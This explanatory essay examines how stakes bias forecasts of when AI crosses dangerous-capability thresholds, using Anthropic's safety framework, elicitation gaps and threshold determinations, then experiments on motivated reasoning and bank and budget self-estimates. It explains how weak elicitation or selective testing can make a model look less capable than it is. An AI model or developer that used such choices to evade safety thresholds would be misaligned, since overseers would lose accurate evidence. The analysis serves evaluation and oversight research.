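# Incentives and motivated bias in forecasts of when AI reaches dangerous capabilities

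## Danger thresholds and who gains when they are crossed early or late

Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities predict when AI models will be able to cause serious harm or help people cause it. Some give a year by which a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Others estimate the probability that AI will take over so much of AI research that progress becomes too fast for the people meant to oversee it. Legislators, company boards and investors plan around these forecasts.

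Most people who publish these forecasts have a *stake* in them, meaning something they gain or lose from what the forecast says, apart from its accuracy. For example, a company sells the models in question, a campaigner wants a new law, and a testing organisation needs access to the models and money to test them. A stake is a good reason to check a forecast but not to dismiss it, since a forecaster who has one can still be right. Whether stakes actually bias AI forecasts, and in which direction, is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret without knowing what the forecasts are about and what depends on them.

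### What a threshold is

A *dangerous capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a rule calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links levels of capability to particular protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have such frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had one since September 2023 and keeps a public log of changes, so its wording is the easiest to use as an example.

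Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two chemical and biological thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

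Both definitions depend on *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the textbook. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one of Anthropic's attempts to measure the uplift from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Teams wrote up research scenarios with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved a lot of time on plans that probably would not have worked. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that this falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody has stated what higher number would have counted as a crossing. Because the threshold is defined in words,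 somebody has to judge whether numerical results meet it.

Test results depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look further from a threshold than it is. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some tests in the framework's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

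The AI research threshold works differently because the worry is speed. Anthropic reasons that if AI automates AI research, every other dangerous capability could arrive very quickly. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. That means double both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

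Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year, and progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate would then produce an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. To meet the threshold, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to produce still more acceleration if it continues.

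### What a crossing costs

For a developer, the most visible drawback of a biological threshold is that the protections inconvenience customers. Anthropic's protections at CB-1 include classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block the dangerous ones, along with some harmless ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the new models' test results, that its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some benign requests because it has chosen a wide safety margin. Anthropic also restricts who can use the less guarded version of a model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, everybody can use the heavily guarded Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work must apply for Mythos. Some of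 the customers with the most use for the model's abilities therefore have to wait for Anthropic to vet them.

Security costs money and probably slows research. The measures Anthropic planned in 2024 for this level included approval from several people for access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), multiple clearance levels for staff, and physical sweeps for bugging devices.

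On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build models, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei called the decision proactive, and Nolan reports no link to a threshold, but it gives some idea of what a developer gives up by slowing down.

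### Forecasts and determinations

"A model will cross CB-2 by 2027" is a forecast, while "This model has not crossed CB-2" is a *threshold determination*, a judgement about one particular model. Anybody can make the forecast, but the determination usually comes from the developer, which has the model, the test results and a commercial interest in the outcome. Determinations are also harder to check against later events. The forecast is wrong if 2027 ends without a crossing, but a model that nobody ever misuses may still have been capable of helping someone do harm.

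Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also involves some forecasting, because the decision has to hold until the next test. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every six months of other improvements. It also required a case that the model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would raise its performance. The 2023 version had set a sixfold buffer, but Anthropic dropped the figure, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how large the buffer should be.

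A company can judge that it has met the AI research threshold on the basis of a forecast alone. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. On 10 November, it told the US stock-market regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), who compares the documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based the November determination on its expectations for later models and on how fast its work was advancing in general, not on anything its existing models had shown. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the research is going.

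It is sensible to let expectations count, because a faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waited for the scores would decide too late. But this leaves outsiders with little to check. According to Zinner, the filing does not name any of the future models or give a size or date for the expected speed-up.

Results can also fall very close to a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to the private version and calculated that the company's own figures implied a 1.97-times acceleration in research, against a threshold of 2. Measurements of research speed are unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal place. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's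 models had already crossed the threshold in July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

### What a crossing obliges Anthropic to do now

Until February 2026, crossing a danger threshold could in principle have required Anthropic to stop training or deploying a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that unconditional promise with two lists for each threshold, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this arrangement. Its industry recommendations are more demanding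 than Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

For the AI research threshold, the gap between the industry recommendations and Anthropic's own plan is wide. The recommendations call for a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states and the most privileged insiders could not use or steal a model to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's plan consists of ambitious security research projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' alignment, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and public reports on all of this with outside review. Some of this work preceded the November determination. The company had launched the security projects by April,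 and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that on 6 October it completed its goal for attacking its own safeguards.

Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk. It will then delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. Otherwise pausing is optional, although the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

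Finding that a model has crossed the AI research threshold is less burdensome for Anthropic than it would have been under version 2.2, so the company has less reason to avoid that finding. This incentive has changed less for the lower biological threshold, because Anthropic still plans to maintain its existing protections there whatever others do.

The thresholds have also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling" referred to the progress of AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons. In July it ruled out counting cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress level. Forecasts made in March and August of when the AI research threshold would be crossed were therefore about slightly different events. More changes may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework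 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports plans for a further policy on the speed of research.

### Who gains from which date

Besides developers, the groups that publish dates include professional forecasters. *Superforecasters* are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research group popularised the term after a US government-funded tournament in the early 2010s. Superforecasters seldom know much about AI to begin with, and organisations recruit them because they have been right about other things.

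The table lists the main gains for each group, inferred from the group's position. Individual members may not care about any of them.

| Party | What an early date brings | What a late date brings |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | An advertisement of power to customers, investors and recruits; support for rules that may burden rivals more | Fewer safeguards and delays for now; a weaker case for regulation |
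| Campaigners for regulation | Urgency, donations and legislators' attention | Time to get laws in place; no embarrassment when a near date passes quietly |
| Opponents of regulation | An argument that foreign rivals are close behind and rules would hand them the lead | An argument that rules are premature |
| Outside testers | Demand for tests, and grants to run them | Easier relations with the developers who grant access; time to build better tests |
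| Academic sceptics | More money and students for AI research generally, their own included | Vindication of published views; attention for harms that AI already causes |
| Professional forecasters | Press coverage and commissions | A reputation for sobriety; little risk that anybody scores the forecast soon |

Almost every row of the table has entries in both columns, and the developers' row has the most. The costs above show why a developer might prefer a late date. The benefits of an early date are easier to miss, because a warning does not look like an advertisement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. Amodei also writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its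 mission. Investors may simply see an early date for automated AI research as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, shareholders are investing in the same event that triggers the company's safety plans. Caution can also please them. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the six-week delay, although one morning's trading is thin evidence of why anybody bought.

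Regulation also creates incentives in both directions. Amodei wants laws that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, undergo independent audits and limit the speed of AI self-improvement. An early date strengthens the case for such laws, and a company that already does much of what they require would spend less to comply than a competitor starting from nothing. It may also prefer one federal set of rules to fifty state ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law. These incentives don't settle whether Amodei's proposals are right, since the proposals could serve both Anthropic and the public.

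Campaigners have the most obvious use for an early date. Nolan writes that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its market debut to demand a ban on self-improving AI. A danger expected in 2060 probably wouldn't have drawn the same crowd. But campaigners also need people to believe their next warning, and people may not if the date passes without incident.

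Unlike the other groups, testers depend on the companies they test. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A tester in that position has reason to stay on good terms with the developer, but also to show funders and the public that it will report bad news. Anthropic recognises the problem in its rules for choosing reviewers, which exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and warn against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI developers.

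Professional forecasters have the least stake in the date, because their reputations depend on accuracy. This incentive is strongest for questions that resolve within a year or two. A superforecaster who predicts that a capability will arrive in 2050 may have retired before anyone can check the forecast.

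## How a stake turns into a biased forecast

Suppose a developer's researchers predict that no model will cross a certain threshold for three years, and one crosses it after a year. They may simply have been wrong. But if the late date suited the company, there are four other possible explanations. The researchers may have persuaded themselves of it, which is *motivated reasoning*. They may have expected an earlier crossing and published the late date anyway, which is *strategic reporting*. People who expected an early crossing may have stayed away from the company, so the average forecast there was already late before anyone had a stake, which is a *selection effect*. Or the researchers may have reasoned well from a test that made the models look weak, because someone earlier in the process chose that test. All four can produce the same published date, but they leave different evidence,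 and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Motivated reasoning

A motivated forecaster has the same evidence as everybody else, but also a preference about the answer. They readily accept evidence that supports the answer they prefer and look harder for faults in the rest, and they sincerely believe the resulting forecast.

The cleanest evidence that a stake biases forecasts comes from experiments outside AI that randomly assign people to opposing sides. If the two sides then make systematically different predictions about the same event, the assignment must have caused the difference, and at least one side must be biased. Comparing the forecasts of AI company staff with those of outsiders can't show that a stake causes bias, because the staff chose their employers and may have held the same views before they joined.

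*Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues, 1993) describes a mock lawsuit in which students were assigned to play one side or the other. They all read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real accident case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000, and they knew that both sides had the same information. Before bargaining over a settlement, the students wrote down what they thought a judge would award. The experimenters promised not to show these guesses to the other side, so the students had no reason to bluff. McAdams (1998), who reviewed experiments in law and economics, reports that the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap almost half the size of the judge's actual award of $30,560. The gap was larger, at $17,709, when the students wrote down what they considered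 a fair settlement.

Two years later Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, reran the lawsuit experiment to find out when the bias arises. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony, while others read it and made their predictions first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. Autor (2006) adds, in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, that everybody could earn an extra dollar by predicting the award to within $5,000. The two sides' predictions diverged only among pairs who knew their roles from the start, as expected, since the others had no side when they made theirs. The settlement rates are more informative, with 94% of pairs settling when they learned their roles late, compared with 72% when they learned them first. People apparently find it easier to read evidence in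 a biased way than to distort an unbiased estimate afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. If AI forecasters are similar, an analyst who forms a view of AI progress and then joins a company should be less biased than one who learns the subject there.

The original experiments probably overstate the effect. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory, with results largely in line with the original. But the effect on predictions of the judge's award fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39, according to effect sizes collected from earlier work in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021).

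Schwardmann and colleagues also studied this question outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions with 473 debaters from 58 countries. Organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion, then give them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the economists asked the debaters how likely various relevant statements were to be true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen border-free area. Accurate answers raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

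After 15 minutes of preparing one side of a motion, debaters were already more inclined to believe facts that favoured that side. The gap between the two sides' beliefs averaged 7.2 percentage points. Debaters were also 5.9 points more confident than their opponents that their side of the motion would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Before the debate, they barely changed how they divided money between charities related to the motion. An hour of listening to the other side's arguments did not reliably narrow any of these gaps, although debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards.

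Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either, possibly because the bias cost debaters little money. Adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side, had a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. The bias cost a debater roughly 19 cents when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts as the others, but just as biased in their confidence about the other rooms.

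Law students favored the side they were assigned when predicting a case's outcome, despite their professional training. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students argue a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student for the government, one for the defendant and one as a Supreme Court justice, and then predict who would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with a fifth of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices. Most students had learned their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier, and those who had known for five days were no more biased. In two of the six classes, Spamann reminded a random half of the students to answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Spamann also points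 out that the 30-point gap between the two sides' lawyers is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased.

*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment that more closely resembles an internal safety test. Participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, some for the university and others for the student. They favoured their own side even though experimenters had told them to be fair and objective. Warnings about the bias did not work in the mock lawsuit either. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that students who had heard about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. Having students list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better.

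A motive may not be what drives all this. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because in some earlier experiments the bias persisted after people had given up their roles and no longer had any reason to want one answer. Somebody who has built a coherent case for one side may keep finding it convincing. If so, selling one's shares in an AI company would not restore neutrality, and a campaigner or academic with no money at stake could become biased by arguing one position for years.

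None of these experiments concerned AI, and the effects they found are a poor guide to the size of the bias among AI forecasters. If the debaters' 7-point gap carried over, and each side accounted for half of it, someone who would otherwise give a 40% chance of a crossing by a given date would say about 36% or 44%. That error is small compared with the usual disagreements about AI. The bias could be larger among AI researchers, who may have spent years at a company and own shares in it, whereas the debaters had their side for little more than an hour. But the law students' extra days made no difference, so the bias may not keep growing with time.

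Motivated forecasters believe what they publish, so they say the same in private and would bet on it. Their bias shows in how they handle evidence. Autor describes a study that asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts they considered comparable when negotiating pay. Both sides could consult the same map, but their choices were self-serving. AI forecasters face a similar choice when they decide which past technologies to compare AI with. Other signs of bias are finding fault with every unwelcome test result while accepting welcome ones at face value, and changing a forecast after changing jobs when no new evidence has appeared.

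### Strategic reporting

A strategic forecaster publishes a different date from the one they believe. The size of the gap depends on how much they gain from the published date and how much they would lose by being wrong.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a model will cross a threshold *m* months from now, on average, and publishes the figure *r*. Each extra month in the published figure brings a gain of *s*. Being wrong brings a penalty of *w* times the squared error, through lost reputation or money. Leaving out a constant for unavoidable uncertainty, the forecaster can expect to receive

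*s r* − *w* (*r* − *m*)²

This is largest when the gain from one more month, *s*, equals the extra penalty for it, 2*w*(*r* − *m*). The best figure to publish is therefore

*r* = *m* + *s* / (2*w*)

A forecaster at a company expects AI to cross a dangerous-capability threshold in 24 months. The forecaster gains $12,000 for each month added to the published forecast and faces a penalty of $1,000 times the squared error in months. The most profitable exaggeration is 12,000 / (2 × 1,000) = 6 months, so the forecaster publishes 30 months. The sixth month of exaggeration brings in $12,000 and adds $11,000 to the expected penalty, since 36 − 25 = 11. A seventh would bring in another $12,000 but add $13,000 to the expected penalty. A campaigner who holds the same belief and faces the same penalty, but gains $12,000 for each month *earlier*, will publish 18 months, so the public sees forecasts a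 year apart from two experts who agree.

The lean depends only on the ratio of the stake to the penalty. Doubling the penalty halves the lean to three months, which is the idea behind paying forecasters by a scoring rule. If nobody will ever score a forecast, *w* is close to zero and the formula puts no useful limit on exaggeration, so the only limit is what the audience finds plausible. Forecasts that put dangerous capabilities decades away are close to this case. The same formula applies to a published probability if the penalty is a multiple of the Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome), except that the published probability must stay between 0 and 1.

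Readers who know about the lean might try to subtract it, but then they will misread honest forecasts. If everybody takes six months off a company's forecasts, an honest employee who publishes 24 months will seem to expect 18. To be understood correctly, the employee has to add six months too. Revisions are easier to interpret than dates. If the stake and the penalty have stayed the same, a forecaster who moves from 30 months to 22 has probably brought their real expectation forward by eight months, whatever the lean was.

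Strategic reporting leaves a mismatch between the forecast and what the forecaster says or does in front of a different audience. A company that publicly expects AI to reach dangerous capabilities in five years, but hires and buys security equipment as if it will happen next year, should have to explain why. Internal emails and private bets can also reveal a mismatch. Outsiders seldom see any of this, so the absence of a visible mismatch is weak evidence of honesty.

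### Caution can look the same

A forecaster with no stake may also name an early date if they think warning too late is worse than warning too early. Suppose each month that a warning is too late does society harm *a*, because people have not prepared, and each month that it is too early does harm *b*, through wasted effort and lost trust. The forecaster is uncertain when the crossing will happen and wants to name the date with the lowest expected harm.

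Consider moving the date one month later. If the crossing has already happened by then, the move costs *a*. If it has not, the move saves *b*. With *F* as the probability that the crossing has happened by the date, it is worth moving later as long as *aF* is less than *b*(1 − *F*). The two are equal when

*F* = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If a late warning does three times as much harm as an early one, *a* = 3*b* and *F* = 1/4. The best date to name is then the 25th percentile, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of a crossing. A forecaster who sees a 25% chance within 12 months and a 50% chance within 24 will name 12 months. That is earlier than the self-interested campaigner's 18, though this forecaster is honest and gains nothing personally. Conversely, a forecaster who thinks false alarms do three times as much harm as late warnings should name the 75th percentile, and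 may then resemble a company trying to play down the risk.

Asking for the median as well as the warning date usually separates caution from strategy. A cautious forecaster has no reason to hide a median of 24 months, but a strategic one will shift that figure too. New evidence can also help tell them apart. Better tests might narrow the cautious forecaster's uncertainty, moving the 25th percentile to 20 months while the median stays at 24. The warning would then be only four months earlier than the median. The strategic forecaster's lean would still be six months, because it does not depend on uncertainty.

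If a warning gives the 25th percentile of a forecast, the crossing should fail to happen by that date three times out of four. Much public argument about early dates misses this. When the date passes without a crossing, critics conclude that the forecaster was alarmist, but the mistake may have been to publish a single date without explaining which percentile it was.

### Selection effects

A group's average forecast can be biased even if every member is honest, impartial and careful, because of who joins the group or whom the surveyors ask. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument about AI researchers. People's expectations of AI depend partly on what they know about it and partly on other things, such as general optimism about technology. Optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI. So the people who know most about AI would, on average, have expected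 fast progress even without that knowledge.

Suppose everyone has the same evidence, but by temperament half the population expects AI to reach dangerous capabilities in 5 years and the other half in 15, for an average of 10. If the first half is three times as likely to go into AI research, the average among researchers will be (0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 15) = 7.5 years. That is 2.5 years earlier than the population's average, even though no researcher has deliberately skewed a forecast or misread a result.

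AI Impacts looked for the effect in a set of public predictions about human-level AI, collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The median prediction from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subfield that directly aims at human-level AI, was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. People outside AI predicted dates several decades later still, though those samples were small and hard to classify. AI and AGI researchers, the groups with the earlier predictions, also made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had found targeted them.

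Expertise could also explain these gaps. AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they know more about it, and AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out. It therefore treats the gaps as an upper limit on the bias: at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everybody else. This limit assumes that hardly anything pushes the groups' forecasts in the opposite direction. The figures also come from a period when many predictions lay several decades ahead. If a specialist now expects AI to reach dangerous capabilities in two years, it makes no sense to add two decades to correct for selection. The argument still gives a reason to expect specialists' forecasts to err on the early side, but it doesn't establish how many months to add.

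Selection can make forecasts later as well as earlier. People alarmed by near dates may refuse to work for a developer or may resign from one, which would leave the remaining staff less worried on average. Others join developers because they expect the danger soon and want to reduce it. Journalists also select forecasts when they choose whom to quote, since a prediction of imminent catastrophe or a famous scientist's flat denial makes a better story than a forecast of slow progress.

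Selection is the most troublesome of the four routes for anyone testing whether a stake biases forecasts, because it produces a correlation between the two without the stake having influenced anyone. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy soon has a good reason to join an AI company and accept shares as pay. Their forecast will match their financial interest, but the forecast came first. Studies of practising lawyers have the same problem. Spamann notes that these lawyers' predictions favour their own side, but that they also have some choice about which side to work for. The best check is a record of what people predicted before they joined. If a researcher's dates were already early as a student and did not move after the first share grant, selection is the more likely explanation.

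### Choices made upstream

Before anyone forecasts when AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold, someone has decided what counts as crossing it, which test will measure it and how hard the testers will try to make the model succeed. A person with a stake can influence these choices, and an honest forecaster who uses the results will inherit the bias without knowing it.

Elicitation can greatly change a model's measured success rate. If a model completes a dangerous task on 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as done when any of them works, the rate becomes 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Both figures are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether a real attacker could make ten attempts and recognise the one that worked. Allowing several attempts is one of the techniques that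 Anthropic admits were missing from some of its early tests. The omission may have had nothing to do with a stake in the result, since weak elicitation is also quicker and cheaper.

The choice of test can also bias a forecast. Suppose a campaign group runs five tests for a dangerous ability on a model that lacks it, and each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A group that publishes only the alarming result misleads its readers even though every number in its paper is correct. A developer can mislead readers in the opposite direction by publishing only the results of tests that missed a real ability. Either can do this without intending to deceive, by accepting welcome results straight away but improving and rerunning the test whenever the result is unwelcome.

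The wording of the question can move a date by years. "When will a model be able to guide a novice through making a weapon?" has an earlier answer than "When will a novice use a model to make one?", because the second also requires a novice who wants a weapon and evades the police. A campaigner may prefer to publicise the earlier date and a developer the later one. People then quote both as forecasts of "AI-enabled bioweapons", and the gap looks like a disagreement about AI progress, although part of it comes from assumptions about whether novices will try and whether the police will stop them.

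Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) that illustrates how bias can enter the evidence itself. Participants acted as detectives questioning people about a mock theft of $100. The experimenters told some detectives that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. Observers who only heard recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, compared with 30% when the detective had expected innocence. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the detectives had an expectation rather than a stake, so the experiment is only suggestive. But it gives reason to doubt that a neutral panel can correct the bias in a safety assessment by reading test results that an interested party produced.

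When bias enters upstream, through choices about how to test a model and which results to publish, the forecaster's reasoning may be faultless and will show no trace of it. Signs of such bias include a test design that changed after the first results came in, tests that the developer ran but did not publish, and scores that jump when an outsider repeats the test with more effort. Finding any of these requires access to the model or to the testing records, which forecasters who work only from published scores do not have.

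### How far to discount an interested report

Any of these routes can make an interested party's report less reliable. The more often the party would give the same report if the opposite were true, the less the report should count.

Suppose a tester has to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a reader initially thinks there is a 40% chance that it has. A neutral tester reports "not crossed" for 90% of the models that have not crossed and, by mistake, for 20% of those that have. An interested tester, who would rather not find a crossing, reports "not crossed" for 98% of the models that have not crossed and for 50% of those that have. These error rates are invented for illustration.

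Out of 1,000 such models, 400 will be dangerous and 600 harmless. The neutral tester clears 540 of the harmless models and wrongly clears 80 of the dangerous ones. The interested tester clears 588 of the harmless models and wrongly clears 200 of the dangerous ones.

| Tester's report | Chance of a crossing, neutral tester | Chance of a crossing, interested tester |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" | 80 out of 620, or 13% | 200 out of 788, or 25% |
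| "Crossed" | 320 out of 380, or 84% | 200 out of 212, or 94% |

An all-clear from the interested tester still lowers the chance of a crossing from 40% to 25%, so a reader who ignored it because of the stake would be discarding evidence. Treating it as neutral and believing 13% would be a worse mistake, since the actual chance is nearly twice that. But when the same tester reports a crossing, the report is stronger evidence than it would be from the neutral tester. Somebody who hopes not to find a crossing will seldom report one by mistake, so only 12 of the 212 reported crossings are false alarms.

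Reports against interest do deserve more weight, but this rule is easy to misapply to AI because it is often unclear which way the interest runs. When a developer announces that its models have crossed a threshold, the announcement counts as an admission only if the developer mainly wanted to avoid the safeguards. If it also wanted to impress investors, it might announce crossings freely, and the 94% would be too high. Interested parties can also admit to minor problems so that people will believe them about major ones.

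If a second tester with the same stake and the same error rates also reports "not crossed", and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance of a crossing falls from 25% to 15%. If both used the same weak elicitation, the second report adds no information and the chance stays at 25%. Several companies clearing their own models with similar tests may therefore provide little more evidence than one company doing so.

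Readers often cannot justify correcting a forecast date for the forecaster's stake. Adding six months to a campaigner's date, or subtracting six months from a developer's, assumes that the reader knows which way the stake biased the date and by how much. Where a party gains from both early and late dates, as developers do, the reader should leave its date unchanged, but give it less weight and allow for a wider range of outcomes around it.

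## Developers forecasting and judging their own models

Like AI developers, large banks and eurozone governments make estimates that affect what they are required to do. Banks estimate how likely their borrowers are to default, which determines how much capital the banks must hold. Governments forecast their own budget deficits, and a forecast above the legal limit brings pressure to cut spending or raise taxes. Economists have compared both kinds of estimate with later outcomes and with estimates by people who had less at stake. They found that banks and governments tended to err in their own favour, by underestimating defaults and deficits respectively.

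### Banks and budgets

A bank's capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it, because borrowed money is cheaper. Since 2007, rules known as Basel II have let large banks work out part of their own capital requirement. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and must hold more capital against the loan if the estimate is higher.

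Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks that were allowed to use their own estimates of default risk to set their capital requirements. Supervisors approved the banks' risk models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates set its capital requirement for some loans and had no effect on it for others. When two banks lent to the same firm, one under each system, they were predicting the same event, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. If the rules had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

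Someone at the banks seems to have known about the risk, because interest rates were higher on the loans with understated estimates, and those rates predicted defaults better than the estimates did. That looks like strategic reporting, but the banks did not simply lower their figures for existing loans when the new system took over, and the underestimates were worse for loans made afterwards. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once something depends on it. If a bank's staff have a reason to prefer models that produce low estimates, the bank can get them without anyone falsifying a number, even when supervisors have certified every model, as they had here.

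Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar bias in the United States by comparing the risk estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower. Their data covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. The banks with the least capital, which had the most to gain from a lower requirement, tended to report the least risk. Their estimates of default probability were up to one percentage point lower, enough to change a typical loan's weight in the capital calculation by a third. The gap was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. It remained after Plosser and Santos adjusted for each bank's usual attitude to risk, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect bolder lending by banks with little capital.

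The euro's budget rules set an explicit deficit threshold of 3% of GDP. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that before the 2008 financial crisis, euro-area governments only once forecast a breach two years ahead, though actual deficits exceeded 3% more often. The excess optimism came mainly from governments already over the limit. Their forecasts of the next year's budget balance were too high by 1.7% of GDP more than the forecasts of non-euro governments whose deficits also exceeded 3%. Part of that gap reflects how badly the crisis hit the euro members that were over the limit. Euro members within the limit made errors similar to those of other governments.

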